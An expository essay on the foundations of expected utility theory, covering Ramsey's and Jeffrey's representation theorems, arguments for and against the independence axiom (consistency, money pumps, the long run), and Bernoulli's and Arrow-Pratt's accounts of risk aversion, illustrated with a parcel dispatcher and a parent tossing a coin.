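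Ramsey needed the gambles because a ranking of worlds gives only their order. He first looks for a P with probability one half. If she prefers one world to another, but doesn't care which of them comes with P and which with not-P, then P is as likely as not. (P must also be something she doesn't care about for its own sake, and Elliott doubts that there are any such propositions.) Now suppose she is indifferent between these gambles:

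- w1 if P, and w4 if not
- w2 if P, and w3 if not

Since each world has probability one half, u(w1) + u(w4) = u(w2) + u(w3). Rearranging gives u(w1) − u(w2) = u(w3) − u(w4), so Ramsey can tell from preferences alone that two differences in utility are equal.

Jeffrey objected that a person's beliefs would change greatly if she came to believe in the experimenter's powers. If the dispatcher thinks a stranger controls the roads and the weather, her beliefs about the mountain pass are no longer the ones the owner wanted to measure. The philosopher Richard Bradley suggests asking her instead to choose as if the options were available, without changing her relevant beliefs. Elliott thinks this may help to the extent that she can do it. It is easy for a gamble that is merely not on offer, but harder for a coin that controls the weather, because she must treat the offer as real while keeping beliefs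 that rule it out.

### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey set out his theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. In this theory, a person ranks propositions, such as "the parcel arrives" or "I send it over the pass", and each has both a probability and a value. A proposition's value is the utility she would expect if she learned it was true.

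Let A and B be propositions that can't both be true. The value of "A or B" is

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If A has probability 0.2 and value 10, B has probability 0.6 and value 2, and they can't both be true, then the value of "A or B" is (0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.8 = 4. This is the average of 10 and 2, weighted by the probabilities of A and B given that one of them is true, which are ¼ and ¾.

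An even gamble between A and B would be worth 6 by the weighted-sum rule, but Jeffrey doesn't ask anyone to rank it. The weights come from the person's own beliefs, and she can't change them to suit an experimenter. Jeffrey's domain has to contain "not A" whenever it contains A, and "A or B" whenever it contains both, except that it leaves out the contradictory proposition. It doesn't have to be closed under mixing. Broome notes that Jeffrey thought the theory's main advantage was that people keep their actual beliefs about causes.

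The theory also replaces the independence axiom with one called averaging. Under averaging, "A or B" ranks between A and B if one is better than the other, and equal to both if they are equally good. Broome explains that averaging is much weaker than independence, which applies to mixtures in any proportions.

A further axiom, impartiality, lets preferences reveal beliefs. Suppose a third proposition C, which excludes both A and B, has probability 0.2 and value 2. B and C are equally good, but "A or B" is worth 4 and "A or C" is worth (2 + 0.4) / 0.4 = 6. The person prefers "A or C" because C is less probable than B and so lowers the value less when combined with A. If the person were indifferent between the two combinations, that would show that B and C were equally probable. Impartiality requires this indifference to persist when any other proposition takes A's place, as long as that proposition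 isn't as good as B and C.

This theory has no final states, because Bolker's axioms imply that we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. In Broome's example, a refreshing swim with friends might or might not involve cramp, and a swim with cramp might or might not end in drowning. The value of each proposition is an average of the values of the more specific ones, so it always depends on beliefs as well as wants. This resembles the 2012 commenter's proposal to assign utilities to outputs directly, with V and no separate u.

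The value of "A or B" doesn't depend on how finely we divide it. If B splits into two halves with probability 0.3 each and values 3 and 1, "A or B" is still worth (2 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 4. This property is called partition invariance, and Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that every reasonable theory of choice must have it.

### The price of the smaller domain

Preferences among propositions fix less than preferences among all gambles do. Suppose the dispatcher cares only whether the parcel arrives on time, and that either of these descriptions might be true of her:

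| | Probability on time | Value on time | Probability not on time | Value not on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.4 | 3 | 0.6 | −2 |
| Optimist | 0.8 | 2 | 0.2 | −8 |

In both rows the overall average is 0, the value Jeffrey assigns to the proposition that is true whatever happens. The optimist's probabilities are twice the pessimist's for anything that involves arrival on time, and a third of the pessimist's for anything that doesn't. If a proposition has value v for the pessimist, it has value 4v / (3 + v) for the optimist, which increases with v. So the optimist and the pessimist rank every proposition in the same order, and the owner can't tell from the ranking whether she expects the parcel to be on time.

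He can't recover a cardinal scale either. The value 0 is two fifths of the way from the worst value to the best for the pessimist, and four fifths of the way for the optimist. Offering M(0.5) in place of the real roads would distinguish the pessimist from the optimist, but Jeffrey leaves out that kind of gamble.

The gap closes if values have no upper or lower limit, because then no such redescription works for every proposition. Another repair is to ask about beliefs directly. Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, improves Bolker's theorem to obtain unique representations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds a relation of "more likely than" that doesn't come from preferences. If the dispatcher judges that the parcel is more likely to be late or lost than on time, she isn't the optimist. This approach gives up Savage's aim of deriving beliefs from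 preferences alone, but it doesn't require her to rank anything impossible.

Jeffrey's values also measure how welcome a piece of news is, which can differ from what an output achieves. If dispatchers usually choose the pass on clear days, the news that a dispatcher has chosen it is a sign of clear weather, but her choice doesn't cause the weather. Broome thinks such objections may succeed against Jeffrey's theory as an account of decision, but that they don't undermine it as an account of value.

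A model that excludes everything a person thinks impossible can leave out options she needs to compare. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours Jeffrey's theory for its "austerity", meaning that the model includes only events the person thinks genuinely possible. But suppose the dispatcher is certain that she won't leave the parcel in the depot. "I leave it in the depot" then has probability zero, so it drops out of her ranking, although she presumably rejected it because it ranked low. In the discussion below the paper, a defender of austerity accepts that a strong version rules out some counterfactuals, and says that "I should have taken the other room" is often a lesson for similar choices in future. That doesn't explain how the dispatcher compares her options today. Another commenter objects that Jeffrey's theory requires a more structured and theory-laden set of objects than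 Savage's does.

The fairness of the draw depends on what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, so describing the fair draw also requires counterfactuals. Bradley and Stefánsson find that Jeffrey's theory lacks counterfactual prospects, and they add them.

### Extending the preferences a person has

Joyce proposes a weaker requirement than a complete ranking, which is that preferences be coherently extendible. The dispatcher may leave gaps in her ranking, but there must be some way to fill them that satisfies the axioms. She need not have a view about M(0.7), for example, but her existing preferences must allow her to rank it without violating the axioms.

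For a finite list of preferences among mixtures with known probabilities, the owner's test from the theorem of the alternative settles whether this is possible, and it uses only preferences she already has. Consider again the dispatcher who had nowhere to put a 24% chance of X2. Suppose a clerk draws one of 133 slips to decide which choice she faces:

| Slips | She prefers | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
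| 30 | X1 for certain | an 80% chance of X2 |
| 100 | a 21% chance of X2 | a 30% chance of X1 |
| 3 | X2 for certain | X0 for certain |

If she always gets what she prefers, her chance of X1 is 30/133 and her chance of X2 is (21 + 3)/133, or 24/133. If she always gets what she rejects, her chance of X2 is 24/133 and her chance of X1 is 30/133. She thinks each of her choices is an improvement, but all of them together make no difference to where she is likely to end up. This is a reason to find fault with her that doesn't mention the missing gamble. (Someone who rejects independence can reply that the value of the whole draw needn't follow from the value of each slip.)

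Coherent extendibility therefore answers the objection that expected utility theory requires people to have endless opinions, but it doesn't by itself determine which domain their preferences must extend to. If a row is contradictory, it is hard to see why a person's preferences should have to be extendible to it.

Gaifman and Liu change the domain instead, replacing Savage's full set of constant acts with just two that aren't equally good. They prove that this is enough to assign utilities to every feasible consequence, meaning one that some act produces with more than zero probability. The result covers acts with finitely many consequences, which they think is all a theory of personal decisions needs. They had proposed this kind of solution in *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015).

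Two constant acts can be enough, as in the Sunday lunch example. Suppose the family can have sandwiches at home or a meal in a restaurant whatever the weather, and we set their utilities at 0 and 1. The probability of sun is 0.5. The family finds "a picnic in sunshine if it is sunny, sandwiches if it rains" exactly as good as a 40% chance of the restaurant, with sandwiches otherwise. So 0.5 · u(picnic in sunshine) = 0.4, which gives the picnic a utility of 0.8 without the family having to rank a picnic in sunshine on a rainy day.

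This example still has two constant acts, while Fishburn's extreme case allows none. If the family cares about the weather even while eating sandwiches indoors, "sandwiches at home" has different values in rain and sun, so it isn't a complete final state.

The system also keeps Savage's assumption that any two acts can be combined into one that follows the first if an event happens and the second if it doesn't. The combined act never has a consequence in a state where neither original act produces it, so combining acts can't put sunshine in a state where it rains. But combining "evacuate" and "do nothing" can give an act that evacuates exactly when a flood is coming, and the flood planner must rank that act even though she can't perform it.

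## Whether a mixture must be worth the weighted sum of its parts

Even if the dispatcher's ranking covers the whole triangle of mixtures, she can rank them by their worst possible result, or give extra value to those that offer a fair chance. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, such a ranking violates at least one of the four axioms, usually independence. But someone willing to give up the weighted sum will also be willing to give up independence, unless there is some reason to accept it.

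Defenders of the weighted sum have appealed to the consistency of a person's aims, to how a trader could exploit someone whose aims are inconsistent, and to the results of gambling many times.

### Steering in a consistent direction

In *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benja (2012) first questions the familiar claim that violating the axioms costs money, since a person might violate them only where nobody can exploit her. Benja instead argues that anyone with a consistent direction in which to steer the future must satisfy independence. People can't foresee every choice they will face, so they need general principles. Benja imagines somebody writing a formula for an AI that will choose on her behalf, and asks what the formula has to look like.

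The argument first requires final states to include everything people care about, whatever that is. A manager, Alice, might give Bob a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a better project and didn't. She is treating "a bonus, after a missed chance" as a different final state from "a bonus". Benja adds only that she must care about a feature of the world, regardless of who controls it. Two AIs with the same preferences and beliefs could come into conflict if each cared about what it in particular had the power to do. So Alice may want Bob to have the larger bonus if the company could have moved him to the better project, but not just because she could have moved him.

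Understood this way, the premise is close to a definition and hard to object to. The next premise is that the value of an output depends only on the probabilities it gives to final states. Benja calls this "not at all a mild assumption", but thinks it follows naturally. If the final states contain everything that matters and the probabilities are right, nothing else about an output matters.

The remaining premise, independence, is that what happens in one branch of a gamble doesn't affect the worth of another. Suppose a being called Omega offers a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has had to leave, in which case the player gets a science fiction book whatever she bet. She should obviously bet on heads, because heads is better if the game goes ahead and her bet makes no difference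 if it doesn't.

Let P and Q be the mixtures that betting on heads and on tails lead to if the game goes ahead, and let R be what happens if it doesn't. The reasoning is that

0.97·P + 0.03·R ≻ 0.97·Q + 0.03·R, because P ≻ Q

Benja compares this with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely, and the only other result would leave its probability unchanged, then we should already think it more likely. This is a theorem about probabilities, because the present probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its probabilities after each possible result. The comparison explains independence well, but it is a weak argument for it, because applying the rule to bets assumes that their attractiveness averages in a similar way, which is what the critics deny.

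The Omega example is also persuasive because the book has nothing to do with the coin. In other cases, what might have happened does seem to matter. If the dispatcher loses a parcel after turning down a route that was certain to deliver it, she may find this worse than losing it when every route was risky. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, hold that how desirable an outcome is often depends on what could have happened instead, and that the Allais choices, the best-known violations of independence, reflect this dependence.

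To get the full axiom, Benja assumes you can never rule out that your AI will face such a choice, for any P, Q and R and in any proportions. The domain matters here, because independence would hardly constrain the dispatcher if it applied only to choices among her four outputs. When we don't know what choices are coming, it is reasonable to prefer a general principle to a list of rulings. But the assumption is false for the flood planner, who can rule out a choice between lotteries in which she evacuates just before floods that nobody could foresee.

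Benja doesn't assume continuity, so the argument also covers the dispatcher with the medicine, who uses punctuality only to break ties. Benja proves that a complete ranking that satisfies independence still has a utility function for its most important concern. For this dispatcher, that function is 0 for X0 and 1 for both X1 and X2, and she always prefers the mixture with the higher expected utility. Benja expects exact ties to be rare. The valley road and the express van would tie if both were certain to deliver, but real vans crash. On Benja's view, the dispatcher should spend her time working out which option is more likely to end in a crash rather than worrying about the extra day.

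### The parent and the coin

Suppose a parent has an old car to give to one of two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright.

Let A be the final state in which the older child gets the car, and B the one in which the younger child does. The parent's preferences are

A ~ B, but ½·A + ½·B ≻ B

If we mix A and B half-and-half with B, independence requires the results to be equally good:

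½·A + ½·B ~ ½·B + ½·B = B

So the toss can't be better than giving the car to the younger child.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) argued against Harsanyi's theory of social welfare using a case of this form, in which society has to choose which of two people to benefit. In Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, a mother has one treat and two children.

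Comparing the toss with simply giving the older child the car shows what goes wrong. If the coin lands heads, the older child gets the car either way. If it lands tails, the toss gives the car to the younger child, and the parent doesn't mind which child has it. So the toss is no better in either branch, and it is no better overall if each branch can be judged alone. But the parent doesn't judge them alone, because the older child's chance of getting the car on heads is what makes it fair for the younger one to have it on tails.

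A commenter on Benja's post doubts that the parent values chance itself. Suppose she is collecting shells, has room in her bag for one more, and finds two that she likes equally. She has no reason to toss a coin and can pick up the one on the left. The commenter thinks she tosses for the car because she wants to show her children that she has no favourite. That is a reason to look again at how we described A and B.

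### Redescribing the final states

If the parent cares whether a child gets the car by a toss or as an outright gift, Benja counts the two as different final states, as with the last seat in the dispatcher's van. Suppose the parent values either child getting the car at 12 after a toss and 10 as an outright gift. The toss is then worth ½ · 12 + ½ · 12 = 12, so the parent prefers it to an outright gift without violating independence.

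Benja supports this by imagining that the parent could instead ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved. The parent thinks either answer is equally likely, so the teacher and the coin give A and B the same probabilities, as far as the parent can tell. A parent who still prefers the coin violates the premise that only the probabilities of final states matter, even without assuming independence. Either the parent cares about something that A and B leave out, or "½·A + ½·B" has no single value.

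This is a strong reply to the original objection, but the same move can excuse any pattern of choice, so if we allow it, nobody ever violates independence. Suppose the dispatcher has ranked her outputs in whatever order she likes, perhaps alphabetically. We can describe each final state by the output that led to it, such as "X0, reached by the pass" or "X0, reached by leaving the parcel in the depot". Then we give every final state reached by her lowest-ranked output a utility of 1, every one reached by the next a utility of 2, and continue up the list. Each output's expected utility is an average of equal numbers, so the order of expected utilities matches her ranking. If she chooses in circles, we can excuse that too by adding the list of available options to each description.

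A defender therefore needs to limit redescription. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's limit is that if a person prefers one outcome to another, the outcomes must differ in some way that justifies the preference. Fairness easily meets this condition, since a parent can reasonably want a fair procedure. "Reached by the pass" doesn't meet it unless something about the pass is worth caring about.

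Benja requires the difference to be a feature of the world no matter who is in charge. That would exclude, for example, a parent who cares about fairness only when she is the one handing out the car.

These limits save independence from being empty, but they also change what it is. We can no longer tell whether somebody violates it just by looking at her ranking. We first have to decide which differences are worth caring about, and people who disagree about whether regret is one will disagree about whether the same choices are rational. (Redescription also brings back impossible mixtures, such as one in which the older child is certain to win a fair toss. That makes it harder for Benja to insist that any mixture might be faced.)

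### Chances that matter in themselves

Benja also claims that the parent's assigning a 50% probability of getting the car is a fact about the world, but that the probability itself is not. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) disagree in *How Valuable are Chances?*, where they treat objective chances as facts that people can value in their own right.

In one example, a father has a spare watch. His son doesn't want it, but is outraged to hear that a sibling will get it. When the father decides to toss a coin instead, the son is satisfied, because he wanted a chance of getting the watch even though he didn't want the watch itself. In another example, a climber tackles only mountains with some risk of death. She doesn't want to die, and refuses climbs that are too dangerous, but a climb without risk seems hardly worth doing to her.

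Stefánsson and Bradley think it is backwards to explain the climber's attitude to risk by a desire for excitement or pride. She would value a simulated climb less even if it were just as exciting, and she is proud because she faced a real risk. Giving the son a chance is part of treating him fairly, so he can't be treated fairly without it.

These examples violate what they call Chance Neutrality, the principle that once we know whether something happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. They then prove that Chance Neutrality leads to the weighted-sum rule. Let L be the proposition that the chances of A1, A2, …, An are α1, α2, …, αn. These are the possible prizes, exactly one of which will occur. The proof starts from Jeffrey's formula for the value of a proposition:

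V(L) = P(A1 given L) · V(A1 and L) + … + P(An given L) · V(An and L)

David Lewis's Principal Principle tells us to believe something to the degree that matches its known chance. It replaces each P(Ai given L) with αi. Chance Neutrality replaces each V(Ai and L) with V(Ai). So

V(L) = α1 · V(A1) + … + αn · V(An)

Stefánsson and Bradley call this result Linearity. They keep the Principal Principle, because someone who ignored it could prefer a 0.2 chance of a prize to a 0.3 chance of the same prize even when they knew both chances. They reject Linearity, mainly because of what it implies about aversion to small and large risks, so they have to reject Chance Neutrality.

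So for the parent, V(A and L) can be 12 when L is an even chance, although V(A) is 10 when the parent simply hands the car over. These are the same numbers as in the redescription, and Stefánsson and Bradley describe their theory as a principled way to redescribe outcomes. The final state now consists of what happens and what its chances were. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that giving up Chance Neutrality doesn't require giving up independence for lotteries over ordinary results, though the parent gives up both.

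The theory also explains why the parent might prefer the coin to the teacher. The coin gives each child a real chance of one half. The teacher may have decided years ago, in which case one child has no chance and the parent doesn't know which.

This only partly avoids the emptiness of unlimited redescription. Given any ranking of mixtures with known chances, and any V that represents it, we can assign the value V(M) to every pair of the form "Xi happened, and the chances were M", for each mixture M. The average over those pairs is again V(M), so even a ranking that looks odd to everyone fits the theory. Stefánsson and Bradley's framework rules out caring about the name of the road, but it needs further conditions to rule out any particular attitude to known chances.

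In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are white or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on white, but would rather bet on "white or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, explains this by letting chances have diminishing marginal utility, so that each increase in the chance of a prize adds less value than the one before.

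Suppose a one-third chance of the prize is worth 0.5, a two-thirds chance is worth 0.8 and certainty is worth 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the 60 balls are either all white or all yellow, with equal probability. We average over these two possibilities:

| Bet | Possible chances of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | ⅓ for certain | 0.5 |
| White | 0 or ⅔ | 0.4 |
| White or yellow | ⅔ for certain | 0.8 |
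| Red or yellow | ⅓ or 1 | 0.75 |

This approach accommodates both common preferences. It still uses a weighted sum, but averages over a person's beliefs about the chances instead of the chances themselves. It offers no argument to someone who doubts that any averaging is required, because Jeffrey's theory assumes it.

### Led to a sure loss

*On The Independence Axiom* summarizes the usual argument, which is that anyone who notices that your preferences violate the axioms can exploit you. If you violate independence, they exploit you in stages, because you prefer one thing before a chance event and another afterwards.

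In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito traces this argument to an example Howard Raiffa published in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white. If you draw orange, you get a prize. If you draw white, you choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. You have to announce at 8.55 what you would choose after a white ball, and you make the real choice at 9.05. Raiffa asks whether your choice after a white ball should depend on what the orange prize was, and whether your announcement should differ from your later choice. People who answer no to both questions accept independence.

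The dispatcher with the common-ratio pattern shows how this can become a loss. Suppose her parcel must first cross a river on a ferry that has a 75% chance of sinking. From the far bank, it can go by a safe road and arrive a day late, or with a courier who has an 80% chance of delivering it on time and otherwise loses it. She has booked the road, and changing a booking costs €1.

Before the crossing, the road gives her a 25% chance of X1 and the courier gives her a 20% chance of X2. She prefers the courier and pays €1 to switch. If the ferry gets across, the road gives her X1 for certain and the courier gives her an 80% chance of X2. She now prefers the road and pays €1 to switch back.

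| | If she keeps her booking | If she switches when she wants to |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry sinks | Parcel lost | Parcel lost, €1 poorer |
| Ferry crosses | One day late | One day late, €2 poorer |

She is worse off whatever happens, assuming that each preference is worth at least a euro to her. *Money pumping* describes the general condition, in which a person prefers a·P + (1 − a)·R to a·Q + (1 − a)·S, though P is no better than Q and R is no better than S. She pays for the first combination before the draw, and afterwards she is willing to swap whichever part she gets for its counterpart in the second. In the ferry example, R and S are both the lost parcel.

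The parent with the car would pay even more. If all that matters is who gets the car, then once the coin has landed, she again faces the option of giving it to one particular child. She prefers tossing a coin to doing that, so she pays for another toss, and does the same after every toss.

#### Looking ahead

A dispatcher who looks ahead can avoid the first trap. She knows that she will want the road if the ferry crosses, so she sees no point in paying for the courier beforehand. Economists call this sophisticated choice, whereas the naive dispatcher takes each decision as it comes.

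But she can lose money too. Suppose she can either choose freely on the far bank or pay €1 before the crossing for a courier booking that nobody can change. She foresees that if she left the choice open, she would take the road, which she now considers worse. So she pays for the booking to protect herself from her later preference, even though she could have had the courier for nothing by choosing it on the far bank.

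In his book *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the sure-loss argument against the objections that an agent could avoid the loss by foresight or by sticking to a plan. He claims to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and a version of independence, but says he can find only something close to one for continuity. The version of independence matters because, as he argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, different versions need different assumptions for their defence and give different amounts of support to expected utility theory.

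#### Machina's and McClennen's answers

On the far bank, the naive and the sophisticated dispatcher both consider only what lies ahead and ignore the risk already run in the crossing. Machina calls the assumption that people choose this way consequentialism, and denies that it holds for someone whose preferences violate independence. In his view, a risk that such a person has already run is over but still relevant to her choice.

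On the far bank, Machina's dispatcher therefore still compares the complete gambles. One gives a ¾ chance of losing the parcel on the ferry and a ¼ chance of reaching the courier, and the other replaces the courier with the road. She preferred the first before the crossing, and the comparison hasn't changed, so she stays with the courier, paying €1 only once and getting what she paid for.

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar answer in 1990, which he called resolute choice. His dispatcher may well want the road when she gets to the far bank, but she sticks with the courier because she decided on that plan at the start. Lotito treats the two answers as substantially equivalent, since they lead to the same choices. But McClennen's dispatcher, unlike Machina's, acts against her current preference to keep to her earlier decision, and a critic may find that harder to accept as rational.

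Machina's answer works well for the parent. In his version of the story, the child who loses the toss can ask for another, and hardly anyone would call the mother inconsistent if she refused on the grounds that the child has already had a chance.

Machina's answer is less convincing for the parcel. Suppose two dispatchers on the far bank have identical parcels and the same choice between road and courier, but one parcel came by the bad ferry and the other by a safe bridge. Machina's answer allows the dispatchers to choose differently, though they agree about everything that can still happen. If they feel that a parcel saved from a bad ferry is one to gamble with, they can say so, but then they have given a reason of the kind Broome asks for. Without such a reason, it is odd to base the decision on a sinking that didn't happen. The dispatcher also needs some way to decide which past risks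 still count, since the parcel survived others before it reached the river.

So the wish to avoid sure losses isn't enough to derive independence. The sure-loss argument also needs the premise that past risks are irrelevant, which is very close to the premise that one branch doesn't affect the worth of another. But the argument does show that a person who accepts the premise about past risks and still violates independence can be led into a sure loss, so they can't dismiss the conflict as a matter of taste.

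#### Which trades are on offer

The ferry example also requires someone who knows the dispatcher's preferences well enough to sell her the right trades. She must be able to change her booking both before and after the crossing, at odds that reverse her preference. If the ferry company allows no changes after departure, she gets the courier she wanted.

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, makes a related point about choices with unknown probabilities. He argues that consistency depends on the contingencies a person herself envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects. He claims that a person can then look only ahead, keep to her plans and still depart from expected utility. Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments have formalized the whole consistency requirement wrongly. In the ferry example, his view implies that the dispatcher's preferences aren't inconsistent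 merely because a theorist can draw a river across her route.

A defender can reply that she doesn't know what trades she will be offered, and that it is better to have preferences that nobody could exploit. That is fair as far as it goes. But safety from a few unlikely trades is worth only so much, and if she cares about the preferences she would have to give up, she may decide to accept the risk. (She could also refuse to deal with anyone who keeps offering to change her bookings.)

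The sure-loss argument establishes independence for every P, Q and R only if a series of trades is possible for each combination. Nobody can sell the flood planner or the parent an impossible mixture, so the argument doesn't apply in those cases.

### The long run

The oldest defence of valuing a gamble at its average utility is that someone who faces it many times will probably get close to that average per gamble. Suppose somebody faces the same gamble n times, the results are independent, and the utility of each has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then the average utility over all n results also has mean μ, but its standard deviation is only σ/√n. By the law of large numbers, this average is more and more likely to be close to μ as n grows.

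The mountain pass gives a utility of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so μ and σ are both ½. The utility for a single parcel is always ½ away from the mean. For 100 parcels, the average utility will be between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95% of the time. For 10,000, it will be between 0.49 and 0.51 about as often. A dispatcher who sends parcels by the thousand and cares about the total has a very good reason to choose the route with the higher average.

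The long-run argument is about thousands of parcels. Suppose the depot earns €10 for a parcel delivered on time, €4 for one delivered late and nothing for one that is lost. A cautious dispatcher might send a single parcel by the valley road, which is sure to earn €4, rather than over the pass, which earns €5 on average. Over 10,000 parcels, the valley road earns €40,000. The pass earns about €50,000, with a standard deviation of €500, so its chance of earning less than the valley road is negligible. She can choose the pass for 10,000 parcels because hardly any risk is left, and still choose the valley road for one. The long-run argument therefore gives her no reason to change her mind about the single parcel.

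The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that the possible outcomes differ each time. The second point is weaker, because small, independent gambles average out even when they are of different kinds. A person who faces many of them therefore has some reason to follow the weighted-sum rule as a policy for all of them.

Averaging doesn't remove the risk when one choice is much larger than the others. If the depot's owner is considering a new warehouse that might gain or lose him €50,000, the 10,000 parcels won't offset that, since their total varies by only about €500.

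Large stakes can make the average misleading. Suppose an investor can stake everything she owns on a gamble that triples it or wipes it out, with equal probability. If we measure utility in money, accepting is worth 1.5 times what she has, so under the weighted-sum rule she should accept each time. After ten rounds, her expected wealth is about 58 times what she started with, but she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten, and otherwise she loses everything. The law of large numbers doesn't help her, because each stake depends on how the earlier gambles turned out.

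Repetition also does less when the results are correlated. If one rockfall can block the pass for a whole season, then all of the season's parcels may be lost together, and sending more of them doesn't bring the average any closer to ½. In general, if each pair of results has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average is

σ · √(r + (1 − r)/n)

This never falls below 0.22 for the pass when r = 0.2, however many parcels the dispatcher sends. The encyclopedia gives the example of a patient who stays ill after one course of antibiotics. The next course is then more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria may have spread.

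Even with independent gambles, the law establishes only a high probability. Every parcel in an endless series could be lost, though the probability of this is zero. Stefánsson and Bradley similarly point out that people who ignore known chances are sure to do worse only over an infinite number of gambles, which leaves open why somebody who gambles once should care.

The argument also requires the utilities of separate results to add up. To most people, ten prizes of $1 million are worth less than ten times as much as one, because money matters less to them as they get richer. And if the owner dismisses any dispatcher who loses three parcels, the third loss is far worse for the dispatcher than the first, and the average over all the parcels she might have sent doesn't determine how she fares.

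## Risk aversion as a nonlinear utility function

A dispatcher who sends a parcel by the valley road for a sure €4, when the pass would earn €5 on average, may still be following the weighted-sum rule. The rule averages utilities, not euros, so if her utility for €4 is more than halfway between her utilities for €0 and €10, the valley road has the higher expected utility. This is what the 2012 commenter meant by saying that risk aversion follows from a nonlinear utility function.

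Suppose her utilities for €0, €4 and €10 are 0, 0.6 and 1. "Nonlinear" describes how u depends on money: the first €4 adds 0.6 and the next €6 adds only 0.4. V is still linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from €0 to €10 adds 0.01 to V, whether it raises the chance of €10 from nothing to 1% or from 99% to certainty. (Some rival rules bend the probabilities too, or instead.)

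### Bernoulli's curve

The idea is much older than the axioms. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated into English in 1954), Daniel Bernoulli imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thinks the poor man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. If so, the ticket's value depends on its owner's wealth as well as on the prizes and odds.

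Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing a gamble by the average utility of its prizes instead of their average amount. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes the utility u(x) of wealth x a multiple of log x, plus a constant. Going from 100 ducats to 200 then adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. He allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom.

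With logarithmic utility, an even chance of ending up with x or y is as good as having √(x·y) for sure. Suppose two players own 100 ducats each and bet 50 of them on a fair coin. Each now has an even chance of ending up with 50 or 150, which is as good as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for sure. Although the game is fair, agreeing to it makes each player about 13 ducats worse off. A player who starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet is worse off by only about 6.

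The same curve explains why insurance can benefit both buyer and seller. A merchant is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, and five ships in a hundred sink on the route. Insurance costs 800 rubles, though the average loss is only 500. By Bernoulli's calculation, the merchant should buy it if he owns less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo, and someone who owns more than about 14,243 rubles gains by selling it to him. If the merchant valued gambles by their average in rubles, he would refuse to buy it.

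Bernoulli also applied his curve to the St. Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize starts at one ducat and doubles with each toss. The average prize is infinite. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth two ducats to somebody who owns nothing and about six to somebody who owns a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, another mathematician, had reached a similar solution ten years earlier, using the square root instead of the logarithm. (Neither curve has an upper limit, so a gamble whose prizes grow fast enough brings the problem back.)

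### Why a concave u favours the sure amount

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define a risk-averse person as one who always prefers getting the average payoff of a gamble for certain to taking the gamble. Under the weighted-sum rule, a person is risk-averse if u is strictly concave, which means that its graph lies below each tangent except at the point where they touch.

To prove this, let m be the average of the gamble's prizes, and let s be the slope of u at m. Since the tangent at m is never below the graph, every prize x satisfies

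u(x) ≤ u(m) + s·(x − m)

Taking the probability-weighted average of both sides turns the left side into V of the gamble. On the right, the average of x − m is zero because m is the average of x. So V ≤ u(m), and the inequality is strict if the gamble has any prize other than m. This is Jensen's inequality. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023) adds the opposite case, in which a person whose u bends upwards prefers the gamble.

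If u(x) = √x, an even chance of €0 or €100 has V = ½·0 + ½·10 = 5. The sure amount with a utility of 5 is €25, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The average prize is €50, so someone with this utility function would give up to €25 of that average to avoid the risk. Economists call the difference between the average prize and the certainty equivalent the risk premium.

The premium depends on what she already has, because the square root flattens out:

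| She already has | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €25.00 | €25.00 |
| €100 | €45.71 | €4.29 |
| €10,000 | €49.94 | €0.06 |

### Measuring the curvature

The second derivative u″ describes how sharply u bends, but it isn't a good measure of risk aversion by itself. If we multiply all the utilities by ten, u″ is ten times as large and every choice stays the same. Dividing by u′ removes the unit. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt proposed this measure in the 1960s:

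A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

To connect it with the premium, let the gamble be m + e, where e has an average of zero and a variance of σ². The premium π is the amount that makes m − π for sure exactly as good as the gamble. If the risk is small, we can approximate u near m with its first two derivatives. The sure amount has a utility of about

u(m) − π·u′(m)

For the gamble, the term in u′ averages to zero and the term in u″ remains:

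u(m) + ½·σ²·u″(m)

Setting these equal gives π ≈ ½·σ²·A(m), which is half the variance times the coefficient.

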